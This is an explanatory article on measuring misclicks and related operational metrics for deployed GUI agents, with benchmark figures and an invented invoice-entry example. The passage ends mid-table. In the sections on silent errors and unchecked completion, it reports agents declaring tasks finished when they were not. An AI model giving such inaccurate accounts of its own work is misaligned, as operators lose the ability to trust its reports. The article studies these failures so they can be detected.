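# Misclick rate and other operational metrics for deployed GUI agents: finding a repeated interaction failure before it corrupts outputs

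## How a GUI agent acts, and why a repeated misclick is dangerous

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates software by clicking, typing and scrolling in its graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and menus that a person would use. Browser agents, which work inside a web browser, and computer-use agents, which can use a whole desktop, are both GUI agents. They are most useful where software has no programming interface for another program to call, as with an old accounting package or a supplier's web portal. Much of the work in such software is data entry, which creates records such as invoices in a ledger, claims in a portal or rows in a spreadsheet.

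A misclick is a click that lands on something other than the agent's intended target. The misclick rate is the number of misclicks divided by the number of clicks whose intended target the operator knows. It is an operational metric, meaning that the operator, the person or firm running the agent, computes it from the agent's daily work rather than from a test before launch. Every agent misclicks now and then, and a single misclick usually does little harm. Misclicks are worth measuring because an agent can also make the same wrong click on hundreds of records, and those records may look exactly like correct ones.

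### The loop

A GUI agent runs a model in a loop. Supporting software captures the current state of the screen, and the model picks an action based on that capture, the task, and the history so far. A tool carries out the action, and the cycle repeats until the model declares the task finished or runs out of steps.

*AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a system that generates practice tasks for GUI agents, used two models to produce each action. GPT-4.1 received the task, a full-screen screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels and the list of earlier actions, and wrote the next action in ordinary language, such as "click the Save button". A second model used that sentence and the same screenshot to write an executable command, such as a click at a particular pixel. Pyautogui, a Python package that controls the mouse and keyboard, then carried out the command. The system used two models because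 GPT-4.1 planned well, but the second model was more accurate at finding the right pixel.

A single model can do both jobs. *MatToolBench* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of standard test tasks for materials-science software, required each model to write an analysis of the screen, a plan and a reason for the next step. The model then output a short piece of code to control the mouse and keyboard, a request to wait for a slow program, or a declaration that the task was done or impossible, which ended the run. The benchmark stopped any run that reached 50 steps.

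In both designs, the tool clicks the given coordinates regardless of what is there, so the agent's first chance to catch a misclick is the next observation, when the model can compare the new screen with the one the click should have produced. If the new screen looks plausible, the agent carries on.

### Grounding

Grounding is the step that turns an intended target, such as "the Save button", into either a place on the screen or an element in the page.

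With pixel coordinates, the model looks at the screenshot and outputs a horizontal and a vertical position. This works on anything that draws to a screen. Wu and colleagues chose screenshots for that reason, since old scientific programs often lack usable descriptions of their own buttons. But the clicks must be precise. When dropdown options are 24 pixels high, a click aimed at the middle of one will select its neighbour if it lands 13 pixels too high or too low, which is about 1.2% of the height of a 1080-pixel screen. A click that was accurate for the screenshot can also miss if the screen changes before the model acts. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a benchmark of long desktop tasks, includes such cases. A defect in the clicking tool, such as a wrong conversion between screenshot size and screen size, can cause a similar miss.

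An agent can instead address elements of the page. It reads the page's underlying structure or the accessibility tree, a list of the buttons, fields and labels on display that browsers and operating systems maintain for screen readers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the original OSWorld benchmark of short desktop tasks, notes that agents there received the state of the machine through either the screen or this tree. When a model names an element ("the third option in the tax list") and the tool finds it, an error of a few pixels no longer matters. But the tool can still find the wrong element, because two buttons may carry the same label or an update may reorder the list and change which option is third. The same review found this brittleness in one of OSWorld's scoring scripts, which located parts of a hotel-booking site by their exact position in the page structure. Any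 change to that structure would make the task impossible to pass.

So a redesign can cause misclicks with either method. This is worse than ordinary inaccuracy because the agent sees the redesigned page on every visit, and a model given nearly the same screen and the same instruction tends to produce nearly the same click.

### Scattered slips and recurring failures

Most people who have watched a GUI agent work have seen an isolated misclick. The agent clicks slightly to one side of its target and opens the wrong menu, sees the mistake in the next screenshot, closes the menu and tries again. Recovering takes a few steps, and the next misclick happens somewhere else for a different reason.

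Errors have the same signature when they share an application, page, element and kind of error. A recurring failure is a group of errors with the same signature that occur far more often than expected from the baseline, which is the error rate the operator measured while the agent was working normally. The cause is in the page, the tool or the way the model reads that screen, and the errors continue until someone fixes it.

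Wu and colleagues recorded an agent repeating a misclick in Avantage, a program for analysing X-ray measurements whose toolbars hold many similar-looking icons. The task was to arrange two spectra for comparison, but each misclick on the toolbar opened another data grid instead of choosing the layout. By step 20 the agent had loaded one spectrum, and the program had 14 grids. By step 40 there were 19, and the agent had still not selected both spectra. The mistake was visible in every screenshot, but the agent kept making it and used up its 50 steps without finishing the task.

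About 30% of the inspected GUI trajectories (full records of individual runs) contained at least one grounding error. The agent corrected itself in half of those runs, but went off course and never recovered in the rest. These figures come from people reading by hand through runs of one model, ByteDance's Doubao-seed-1-8, on specialist software that agents find unusually hard. They are a rough guide to what happens after a grounding error and should not be used as a baseline.

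They are also measured per run, not per click, and a much lower error rate per step can produce them. GUI tasks in the benchmark took roughly 35 to 42 steps on average. If errors occurred independently at each step with probability *p*, a 30% chance of at least one error in 40 steps would mean 1 − (1 − *p*)^40 = 0.30, which gives a *p* of about 0.9%. The Avantage case suggests that errors are not independent, since one misclick led to many more like it. If errors cluster, the same 30% of runs would contain more of them, so the average rate per step is probably higher than 0.9%.

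An agent can also repeat itself without clicking a wrong icon. In another inspected run, the agent had to open a file through an import window in Materials Studio, a molecular modelling program. It clicked back and forth between two neighbouring entries in the side panel, and the window was identical at steps 45 and 49.

### Silent errors

In the Avantage and Materials Studio failures, the agent ran out of steps and left the task unfinished, so an operator could have found the failures by checking the list of unfinished tasks. A recurring failure is more dangerous when the agent still finishes the task, because it won't appear on that list.

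A silent error produces a wrong result without stopping the program or triggering an error message. Wu and colleagues found examples in the part of their benchmark where models wrote code instead of clicking. Some scripts used nanometres where the task called for ångströms, a tenfold error, and still ran to the end. Silent errors can also occur in forms. A form can reject a letter in a number field, but every option in a dropdown is a valid entry, so the software accepts a neighbouring option selected by mistake.

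The operator also cannot rely on the agent's report that it has finished. In one Avantage run, the agent declared the task done after six steps with nothing loaded, apparently because it mistook a toolbar tab, which the program highlights by default, for a sign of success. Depending on the model, 40% to 70% of the GUI runs that the agents ended themselves had not met all the criteria.

Repeated silent errors are more dangerous than scattered ones, which vary enough that a colleague will query some of them. When the same error recurs, every affected record is wrong in the same direction, so totals drift instead of the errors cancelling out. A wrong value that appears often enough also starts to look normal, and later work can reuse it. One task in *OSWorld 2.0* has the agent file an expense claim and recover missing employee details from an earlier report. This is sensible, but it would also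 copy any mistake in those details into the new claim.

### How well agents do on long tasks

Agents have improved on long desktop tasks but still fail to complete most of them. *OSWorld 2.0* has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Epoch AI explains that full completion is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints met. In the original paper of June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 20.6% full completion and a 54.8% partial score. The highest results since then on Steel.dev's leaderboard are 41.7% full completion and a 77.9% partial score, for Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic reported those itself, on modified tasks and grading, so they are not directly comparable with the June figures. Results can vary considerably with the set-up. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's table, which Vellum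 reproduces, gives 39.6% full completion, while a run by Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark, gave 31.4%.

For someone who runs an agent on data entry, the gap between the two numbers is the main worry, because a record with nine of its ten fields correct earns a partial score of 90% but is still wrong.

Misclicks still matter, even if they are no longer the main reason agents fail. *OSWorld 2.0* found, roughly, that its agents handled individual actions well and failed because they dropped constraints, missed new information or guessed when they should have asked. But the agents also skipped verification and spent under 7% of their budget on detecting and repairing their own errors, so although such agents may misclick rarely, their misclicks have a good chance of going uncorrected. Dong (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, scored agents on more than 2,800 intermediate subgoals instead of the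 final result alone, and still lists click-based mistakes among the failure modes. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on that measure, against 83.4% on OSWorld. Dong also points out that scoring only the end state hides what kind of mistake an agent made, which matters because mistyping and misclicking need different remedies.

### An invented example: the invoice agent

In a hypothetical example, a company uses a GUI agent to enter 2,000 supplier invoices a day into its accounting software. Each invoice takes 10 clicks, so the agent makes 20,000 clicks a day. At the baseline misclick rate of 1%, 200 of those are misclicks.

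If those misclicks are independent, 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, of invoices will have at least one, which is about 190 invoices a day. But the misclicks land all over the form, and many only hit empty space or open the wrong menu, after which the agent tries again.

Then the software vendor redesigns the entry page. One invoice in five needs a tax rate from a particular dropdown, so the agent uses that dropdown 400 times a day. After the redesign it still means to pick the correct rate, but in 60% of uses the click selects the neighbouring one:

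2,000 × 1/5 × 0.60 = 240 wrong invoices a day

That is 12% of all invoices. At the baseline rate, the company would expect about 4 misclicks a day on this dropdown, so the new figure is 60 times that. The number of invoices affected is still close to the 190 or so that contained a misclick on an ordinary day before the redesign. But the misclicks now fall on one field, where the agent does not notice them and the form accepts them.

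The neighbouring rate is a real tax rate, so the form accepts it and the invoice saves with the usual confirmation. The agent still reports 2,000 invoices entered each day. If the redesign goes live on Monday morning and nobody notices the error, the ledger will contain 1,200 wrong invoices by Friday evening.

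## Defining the misclick rate

To catch a failure like the one on the invented company's tax dropdown, an operator has to count misclicks the same way every day. The misclick rate is the number of misclicks divided by the number of clicks with a known intended target. Deciding what to count is harder than calculating the rate, because published definitions disagree about which wrong clicks are misclicks.

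For each click, the operator compares the element the agent meant to click with the one it hit. The operator can find the intended element in the agent's stated reasoning, such as "choose 20% in the tax list", or in its structured action if the agent refers to elements by name. A browser or operating system can report which element received the click.

Sometimes a model chooses 20% in its reasoning but names the element for 5% in its structured action. The operator should treat 20% as the intended target, because the mistake happened in grounding, the step where the model turns an intention into an element. The reasoning must have been written before the click, because a model asked to explain a click on 5% afterwards may well give a reason for choosing 5%.

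### Misclick or wrong choice

A wrong choice is a click that lands where the agent intended, but on the wrong target for the task. For example, an agent might misread an invoice's 20% tax rate as 5% and accurately select 5%. The ledger then looks the same as if the agent had aimed for 20% and hit 5%.

Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, distinguish missing the intended target from choosing the wrong one. They sorted GUI agent failures into four kinds, including grounding errors, in which the model intends the correct visible target and picks a suitable type of action, but the click misses. They used this label only when the model's reasoning named the right target. If it named a different one, they attributed the failure to a misunderstanding of the task or the screen. For example, one agent misread a spreadsheet and entered a formula under Total Hours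 instead of Total Earned. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction, and gives clicking "Sign Up" instead of "Log In" as an example of a misunderstanding that leads to an accurate click on the wrong button.

*SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition. Its framework for handling errors in AI agents lists 36 types of exception drawn from 55 studies, including "UI Element Misclick". This occurs when an agent selects an incorrect element, such as a neighbouring or similar button, although the correct one is present. The definition doesn't depend on which element the agent intended to click, so the accurate click on 5% also counts as a misclick.

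An operator is better off using the narrow rule for the misclick rate and counting wrong choices separately over the same clicks, because the two errors need different fixes. Larger buttons or a correction to the screenshot scaling may fix misclicks but won't help an agent that misreads invoices. The broader definition combines both errors into one rate, which can stay flat while one gets worse and the other gets better. It does, however, work for agents that write no reasoning, and it doesn't depend on the reasoning accurately describing how the model picked its coordinates. It is also closer to what the owner of the ledger cares about.

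Occasionally the agent chooses the wrong target and also misses it. Choi and colleagues' rule counts this as a wrong choice, since the record would have been wrong even if the click had landed where the agent intended. Counting it as a misclick instead would hardly change the rate. If 1% of clicks miss, 1% are wrong choices and the two are independent, both errors occur in 1 of every 10,000 clicks.

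### Hard cases

Operators should settle the awkward cases before they start counting, because a later change of rule makes the old baseline useless.

Sometimes the agent clicks the right spot, but something else receives the click. A reminder window may have opened over the Save button, or a banner may have loaded since the last screenshot and pushed the buttons down. Both are misclicks, even though the coordinates were right when the model chose them. Zhou and colleagues have a separate category, "UI Not Ready", for clicks on a page that is still loading or rearranging itself. That category is worth recording as the cause, but the click still belongs in the misclick rate because it can put wrong data into the ledger just as easily as a badly aimed click can.

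A click that reaches the right element but does nothing is a no-effect action, not a misclick. Choi and colleagues, however, count repeated clicks on the right area as grounding errors if the screen doesn't change. It is often hard to tell a near miss from a dead button using only screenshots, but an operator who knows which element received the click can tell them apart. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), a benchmark of how agents cope with their own mistakes, also lists "ineffective action" and "grounding failure" as separate types.

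The same logic applies to a double click that registers only once. The agent hit the right element, so this isn't a misclick, even if the file didn't open. *Fara-1.5* (2026), a paper on training environments for GUI agents, lists performing the wrong interaction on the correct item as a separate error. A double click should count as one click in the denominator, however many times it registers.

Choi and colleagues treat a drag as a grounding error if the agent meant to select the right object or range but selected the wrong one. The simplest rule is to count each drag as one click, and as one misclick if either its start or its end point misses. Drags will then look worse than clicks simply because they have two points that can miss. If each point has a 1% chance of missing, about 2% of drags go wrong. An agent that drags a lot therefore needs a separate misclick rate for drags.

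When an agent clicks the wrong field and then types into it, only the click counts as a misclick. Counting the typing as well would count one mistake twice. If the agent reached the wrong field with the Tab key, the error is not a misclick because there was no click. The misclick rate also excludes some of the "action errors" in *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge agents' work. That category combines inaccurate coordinates with wrong keystrokes and invalid commands, and a command that the tool cannot read produces no click.

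Misread icons are the least clear-cut case. If an agent writes "click Save" but mistakes the Delete icon for the Save icon and clicks the centre of it, this is best counted as a misclick, because the agent named one control and clicked another. A log can record the named control and the clicked one, but not how the model interpreted the icon. The event could also be classed as a perception error, since the coordinates matched the icon the model took to be Save. The choice can matter a good deal. In tests of *Plover* (2026), a system that lets people steer a GUI agent through its plan, perception errors made up 7 of 26 breakdowns and grounding failures another 5.

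Finally, some intended targets remain unknown. The reasoning may say only "continue with the form", or "click Submit" on a page with two Submit buttons. The operator should leave such clicks out of both halves of the formula and report how many there were. With *M* misclicks among *K* clicks with known targets, and *U* clicks with unknown ones, the true rate over all clicks lies somewhere between these limits:

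*M* ÷ (*K* + *U*) and (*M* + *U*) ÷ (*K* + *U*)

Suppose the hypothetical invoice agent's target is unclear for 5% of its 20,000 daily clicks, and 190 of the remaining 19,000 are misclicks. The reported rate is 1%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0.95% to 5.95%. The upper limit is unlikely, but vague reasoning may well be more common on confusing pages, where misclicks are also more likely.

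### Ten clicks under both rules

The log below is also invented. It contains far more errors for one invoice than a working agent would make, to show where the rules differ.

| Click | Agent meant to click | Element that received the click | Task required | Choi and colleagues' rule | Zhou and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New invoice | New invoice | New invoice | Correct | Correct |
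| 2 | Supplier list | Supplier list | Supplier list | Correct | Correct |
| 3 | Ashby Ltd | Ashby Ltd | Ashby & Sons | Wrong choice | Misclick |
| 4 | Date field | Date field | Date field | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | 14 March | 21 March | 14 March | Misclick | Misclick |
| 6 | Tax list | Tax list | Tax list | Correct | Correct |
| 7 | 20% | 5% | 20% | Misclick | Misclick |
| 8 | Office supplies | Office supplies | Office equipment | Wrong choice | Misclick |
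| 9 | Unclear ("continue with the form") | Attach file | Next | Left out | Misclick |
| 10 | Save | Print, after a banner moved the buttons | Save | Misclick | UI Not Ready |

Under the narrow rule, 3 of the 9 clicks with known targets are misclicks, or 33%. Two of the nine, or 22%, are wrong choices. Zhou and colleagues give no formula for a rate, but under their definition 5 of 10 clicks are misclicks, or 50%.

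Only the date and tax rate clicks count as misclicks under both definitions. If a better model read the supplier's name correctly at click 3, the broad rate would fall to 40% but the narrow rate would stay at 33%. Anyone comparing misclick rates from two teams or vendors needs to know which definition each used.

### Choosing a denominator

The same misclicks can also produce very different percentages depending on what the operator divides by. In the invented example, the redesign raised the misclick rate on the tax dropdown from 1% to 60% and left the rate on all other clicks at 1%. The agent now makes 240 misclicks a day on the dropdown and 196 elsewhere, 436 in all. The table assumes that errors are independent and that the company gives the agent its invoices in batches of 50, with each batch counted as one task.

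| Denominator | Question it answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clicks | How accurately does the agent click overall? | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Tasks (batches of 50 invoices) | How many runs contained any misclick? | 99.3% | almost 100% |
| Records (invoices) | How many records did a misclick touch? | 9.6% | 20.3% |
| Uses of the tax dropdown | Is this element failing? | 1% | 60% |

The rate per click is the best headline figure, and the right one for comparing two models on the same work, but it can hide a failure on an element that the agent rarely uses. If only 40 invoices a day needed the dropdown, the same 60% failure would raise the overall rate from 1.0% to about 1.1%, which few people would notice. The rate per use of that element would still rise to 60%. An operator looking for recurring failures therefore needs the rate per use of each element, even though this requires a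 separate count for each one.

The company can use the rate per record to estimate how many invoices might need checking, but not how many are wrong, since many misclicks do no harm.

Rates per task, such as the 30% from Wu and colleagues, are common in research but the hardest to carry over to production. Choi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, made grounding errors in 27.5% of 316 desktop tasks from OSWorld and in 70.0% of 50 web tasks from a benchmark called WebForge. They attribute the high web figure to dense pages with many small targets. In both cases a task counts once whether it contains one misclick or twenty. They also labelled only tasks that failed at least in part, so the figures leave out misclicks that the agent corrected on the way to full success. Long tasks also raise the rate, and in the invented example it is already so close to 100% before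 the redesign that it can hardly rise further.

### The misclick rate in usability testing

Designers used the term "misclick rate" before operators of GUI agents did. In usability testing, people try out a prototype while software records their clicks. Maze's *[Prototype test] Understanding your prototype test results*, a help page for one such tool, defines the misclick rate as the average percentage of clicks outside the prototype's hotspots, the areas the designer made clickable. Maze's glossary describes a misclick as a click outside the intended target, which may point to "confusion or friction in the design".

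Maze's usability measure defines the intended target as the one the designer intended, so a person who deliberately opens the wrong menu has misclicked. Under the narrow definition, an agent that did the same would have made a wrong choice instead. The usability measure is therefore closer to Zhou and colleagues' definition. It also has a different purpose, since a designer can redesign a page that has a high misclick rate, but someone running an agent on a vendor's software usually can't.

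Averaging session percentages can also give a different result from dividing total misclicks by total clicks. If one session has 1 misclick in 2 clicks and another has none in 98, the average is 25%, but only 1% of all clicks were misclicks. For an agent, the operator should pool the clicks from all sessions.

### Click accuracy on grounding benchmarks

Grounding benchmarks come closer to what an operator wants to know. They give a model a screenshot and an instruction that identifies one element, then check whether the point the model returns falls inside that element. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with high-resolution screenshots of professional software, where targets are small. The best model scored 18.9% when the benchmark came out. In September 2026, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 92.7% for the company's new flagship model, compared with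 87.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol.

The misclick rate could be well below the 7.3% obtained by subtracting 92.7% from 100%, or above it after a bad redesign. For the invoice agent, a rate of 7.3% would mean 1,460 misclicks a day instead of 200.

An agent's misclick rate in deployment can differ from its benchmark error rate mainly because the mix of targets differs. The *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard* lists 1,581 targets in programs such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB. Word, PowerPoint and Excel together account for 230, about 15%, and no accounting package is included. Developers who follow Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) can expect reliable clicks on ordinary buttons and input fields, but more trouble with checkboxes, dropdown arrows and other tiny targets. If an agent misses 0.5% of large targets and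 10% of small ones, it will miss 8.1% of targets on a benchmark where 80% are small, but only about 1% on a form where 5% are small.

The screenshots are also fixed, so nothing can move between the picture and the click, and no reminder window can open over the target. The operator's set-up also affects accuracy. Anthropic warns that if the screen size given to the model does not match the image it receives, every click will be consistently off. Shrinking a screenshot from a 4K display to 1280 by 720 reduces a 16-pixel checkbox to about 5 pixels. OpenAI reports its best score across reasoning-effort settings, and notes that results from its research set-up may differ slightly from those of the production version of ChatGPT.

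A benchmark of this kind gives the model one instruction and one attempt, whereas an agent in production has earlier screenshots and actions in its context, which can make its clicks less accurate. When Choi and colleagues added full screenshots from past runs to GPT-5.4-mini's context, the share of OSWorld tasks with a grounding error rose from 27.5% to 36.1%. An agent in production can also try again after a miss. A misclick does little harm if the agent corrects it, but if the agent repeats the same click, one difficult icon can add a dozen misclicks to the log.

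A benchmark score can't replace a baseline, but it is useful for choosing a model, since a model that often misses small icons in a static screenshot is unlikely to do better when the page is moving.

### No published rate from production

No operator appears to have published a misclick rate from production. The nearest substitute comes from benchmark runs in live software. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Dong and colleagues found that 86.3% of Claude Opus 4.7's clicks and 92.5% of its successor's made progress on the task. The remaining 13.7% and 7.5% are probably well above the misclick rates, because they also include wrong choices and accurate clicks that achieved nothing.

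Even a published misclick rate would be hard to apply to another deployment. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of blind people using GUI agents to operate desktop programs, found that success varied with the structure of the application, the visibility of its controls and the type of task. Some participants also stopped giving the agent certain kinds of task after it had failed at similar ones. Similarly, if staff in an accounts department start entering the difficult invoices themselves, the agent's misclick rate will fall even though its clicks are no more accurate. The operator should therefore record which work the agent received along with the rate.

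## Other rates to track beside it

In the invented invoice example, the misclick rate rose from 1.0% to 2.2% after the redesign. An operator would know from this that more clicks were missing their targets, but not whether the agent noticed and corrected the misses, or how many wrong tax rates reached the ledger.

Seven other measures help answer those questions. Several need only screenshots and a list of actions, so they are easier to collect than the misclick rate, which also requires the intended target of each click. However, these easier measures miss the tax dropdown failure.

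### No-effect rate

No-effect rate = actions that should have changed the screen but did not ÷ actions that should have changed the screen

One rate to track is the share of actions that leave the screen unchanged. Its denominator leaves out deliberate waits and clicks on a field that already holds the cursor. A short program can count these actions by comparing the screenshots before and after each one. A high rate points to dead buttons, frozen pages or clicks on empty space. Clicks on empty space are usually misclicks too, so this rate overlaps with the misclick rate and the operator should not add the two together.

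Comparing screenshots can produce both false alarms and missed failures. A slow page can look unchanged for a second or two after a successful click, and an on-screen clock can make a frozen page look as if it had responded. *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system, VLAA-GUI, that handles slow pages by telling the agent to wait and look again before deciding that a click failed. The operator's program can do the same, and can leave the clock out of the comparison.

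The larger gap is that the no-effect rate leaves out wrong clicks that change the screen, such as opening the wrong menu or picking the wrong tax rate.

### Repeats and returning screens

An agent whose click fails can try something else or click again in the same place.

Repeat rate = failed actions that the agent tries again unchanged ÷ failed actions

One retry is often sensible because the page may have been slow. Further retries are usually a waste, and a high repeat rate suggests that the agent isn't reading the result of its own actions. But the repeat rate misses an agent that varies its clicks slightly without making progress. To catch this, the operator can count how many of the most recent screens match the current one and report the share of tasks in which that count reaches a chosen limit.

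VLAA-GUI uses both ideas while the agent is running, in a component called the Loop Breaker. It keeps two counters:

- The action counter looks at the last two actions and counts those that match the current action and produced no visible change. At two, the agent must change how it interacts with the program, for example by using a menu instead of a keyboard shortcut, or a command line instead of a menu.
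- The screen counter looks at the last three screens and counts those that match the current one, including the current one itself. At three, the agent must change its whole strategy, for example by editing the file with code instead of searching through menus.

Before giving up, the agent needs evidence that the task is impossible, and a counter reaching its limit is not enough. After every action, another model call takes the recent history and outputs "keep" or "switch". A "switch" bans the repeated action, so the agent must choose a different one.

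A counter that compares only the last three screens would miss a loop in which screens alternate, as in the Materials Studio run described earlier, because the same screen never appears three times in a row. Only the model call could catch it. To count such loops without a model call, an operator should compare perhaps the last ten screens. In data entry, the count also has to restart with each record, because the agent correctly returns to the same blank form for every invoice.

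Han and colleagues tested the Loop Breaker on OSWorld. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of 100 steps, it cut the share of steps spent in loops from 4.9% to 2.8% and raised the success rate from 67.0% to 68.8%. But with a limit of 15 steps, success fell from 49.3% to 43.2%, because changing approach also uses up steps. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 looped less, and at 100 steps the Loop Breaker made almost no difference to its success rate. The team set the Loop Breaker's limits of two and three by hand and did not test other values, so these are only reasonable starting points.

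### Recovery rate

An agent that stops repeating a failed click has not necessarily done anything useful instead.

Recovery rate = failed actions followed by a correct corrective step ÷ failed actions

In *Don't Act Blindly*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model repeats a failed action and how often it recovers. They used recorded phone tasks with known correct steps. In each test, they showed the model a screen and a history claiming that it had just taken a wrong action there, such as tapping slightly to one side of a button. The screen was the one from before that action, so the model saw an unchanged screen and had to work out that the action had failed. They counted a repeat if the model issued the same action again, and a recovery if it issued the correct action from the recording.

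The last column below is 100% minus the other two, assuming no action counted as both. The team's own model, VeriGUI-7B, predicts the effect of each action and checks the prediction at the next step.

| Model | Repeats the failed action | Recovers | Does something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11.0% | 21.9% | 67.1% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 13.4% | 45.5% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.0% | 37.0% | 48.0% |
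| VeriGUI-7B | 15.6% | 52.5% | 31.9% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 43.3% | 10.7% | 46.0% |

Choosing a model by repeat rate alone would favor GPT-5.1, which recovered less than half as often as UI-TARS-7B, a much smaller open model from ByteDance. In about two thirds of the tests, GPT-5.1 neither repeated the old mistake nor made the recorded correction. Some of its actions in those tests may have been sensible, since the test accepts only one answer and a person might have taken another route.

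GPT-5.1 may also have noticed the failure and then missed again. To recover, a model has to pick the right type of action and give it the right target or text. UI-TARS-7B picked the right type in 72.5% of tests and the right target or text in 62.8% of those, which gives its 45.5% recovery rate. Zhang and colleagues don't give this breakdown for GPT-5.1, but on ordinary steps from the same phone tasks, GPT-5.1 got the target or text right 30.0% of the time, compared with 60.6% for UI-TARS-7B.

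*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* supports that explanation. Its benchmark, GUI-RobustEval, replays a real mistake on a live desktop, then lets an agent take over and try to finish the task. GPT-5.1 recognised the mistake in 33.9% of cases alone and in 34.6% when Jedi-7B, a smaller model, handled the clicking. But when the agent took over one step after the mistake, GPT-5.1 finished 16.5% of tasks alone and 44.2% with Jedi-7B. An agent that notices an error still has to click the right button to undo it.

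Delay also makes recovery harder. Five steps after the mistake, the pair's success rate had fallen to 29.1%. The strongest agent in the test, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Plus, fell from 46.1% to 33.5% over the same interval. All these models are well behind current ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to what an agent would do today, but the difference between repeating and recovering is likely to last longer.

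A model can get more steps right yet become worse at recovering from errors. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small model only on successful runs, which contained no failed actions, the share of steps it got right rose from 31.2% to 42.6%, but its recovery rate fell from 35.0% to 29.7%. After they replaced 30% of the training examples with artificial failures, its recovery rate was 45.5%. Operators should therefore still check what happens after the remaining misclicks when a model update lowers the misclick rate.

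Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes a failed action leaves the screen unchanged, which excludes clicks that open the wrong page, changes that stop halfway, and crashes. It also excludes a click that selects the neighbouring tax rate. An operator who finds failed actions by looking for unchanged screens will miss the same failures, so the repeat rate and recovery rate will cover only the failures that were easiest to see.

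### Extra steps over a reference path

Extra steps = steps the agent took − steps in a reference path

The reference path is a short, correct way of doing the task. To compare tasks of different lengths, the operator can divide the agent's step count by the reference path's instead of subtracting. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) provides a human path for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks and reports that the leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. That range is probably out of date because it describes agents from mid-2025.

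Counting extra steps reveals almost any visible problem, including loops that neither counter recognises and mistakes that the agent repairs. Extra steps also add time. Abhyankar and colleagues found that steps late in a task could take three times as long as early ones, because the system they timed sent the model its whole history at every step.

This measure suits data entry especially well because invoices are much alike. A clerk can enter a few to provide the reference, and any page where the agent suddenly needs three more clicks than usual is worth checking. The operator should also include unfinished tasks. Zhang and colleagues average extra steps over completed tasks only, which can make an agent look efficient because it finishes only the easy ones.

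A low click count doesn't always mean that the agent did the task correctly. An agent that fails to attach the scanned invoice uses several fewer clicks, and an agent that picks the wrong tax rate uses the same number as one that picks the right rate.

### Tasks declared done without a check

Unchecked-completion rate = tasks declared done without a check ÷ tasks declared done

The formula needs a strict definition of a check. Nearly every agent receives a screenshot after its last action, so if viewing that screenshot counted as a check, the rate would always be close to zero. It is more useful to count a check only when the agent looks at the saved result after its last change and compares it with the values the task asked for.

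No published figure matches this definition, but Han and colleagues measured how often agents declared a task done when it wasn't, which is close to it. Without special checks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this on 105 of 361 OSWorld tasks, which accounted for 95.5% of its failures. In VLAA-GUI, the agent writes down visible signs of success at the start and looks for them at every step. When it claims to be done, a separate model call reviews the claim. These checks reduced the false claims to 91.

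In one run, the task was to turn a presentation's slide numbers red. The agent changed one master slide, the template that sets the look of other slides, and reported the task done. The reviewing model rejected the claim because the number on screen was still grey. The agent then found and changed a second master slide and reported the task done again. The colour was now right, but the agent had not saved the file, so the reviewer rejected that claim too and accepted only the third.

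Checks help, but even with them, about 26% of Sonnet 4.6's completion claims were false. A low unchecked-completion rate therefore shows that an agent usually checks its work, but doesn't show that its records are correct. Checks also take time. On a set of 60 OSWorld tasks, they raised the average number of actions from 17 to 27, and with Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of 50 steps, the success rate was about 3 percentage points higher without them.

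### Wrong-value rate

Wrong-value rate = finished records with at least one wrong value ÷ finished records checked

The owner of the ledger would ask for this number. It covers every wrong entry, whether it came from a misclick, a misread invoice, a typing error or something else, and whether or not the agent noticed. Measuring it takes more work than counting unchanged screens, because someone has to read values back from finished records and compare them with the original documents.

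The operator should count records as well as fields. If each invoice has ten fields and 12% of invoices have one wrong field, the error rate per field is 1.2%. That rate makes the problem look minor, even though 240 invoices a day need correcting.

The comparison must also be exact. If the task names a colour code, a font size or a file path, VLAA-GUI's reviewing model must be able to read that exact value on the screen or in the record of the run. A colour that looks about right isn't enough. Even so, Han and colleagues warn that a plausible screen can hide wrong file contents or unsaved changes. For invoices, checking the ledger entry is safer than checking a screenshot of the form.

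A high wrong-value rate doesn't identify the cause, and operators can detect it only after the agent has entered wrong values. The rate also excludes missing records. If the agent skips an invoice, there is no finished record to check, so the operator still needs to compare the number of invoices received with the number entered.

### Which failures are most common

How much attention each rate deserves depends partly on what usually goes wrong, and the evidence on that is mixed.

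Zhang and colleagues argue that no-effect failures are the main problem. They cite MemGUI-Bench, a benchmark of memory in phone agents, as reporting that timeouts caused by repeated ineffective actions made up 72.3% of all failures in 1,265 task runs. That figure is second-hand, and it describes how the runs ended, which may not be how they first went wrong. For example, an agent that has forgotten the price it was supposed to copy may tap around until its steps run out.

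GUI-RobustEval instead classifies failures by their root cause. Experts reviewed failed OSWorld runs by 12 agents, identified the step that caused each failure, and labelled it with one or more of 11 error types. For each type, the table gives the number of labels and the average success rate of agents that later took over after such an error.

| Error type | Labels | Success after the error |
|---|---|---|
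| Grounding failure | 105 | 35.2% |
| Ineffective action | 68 | 42.6% |
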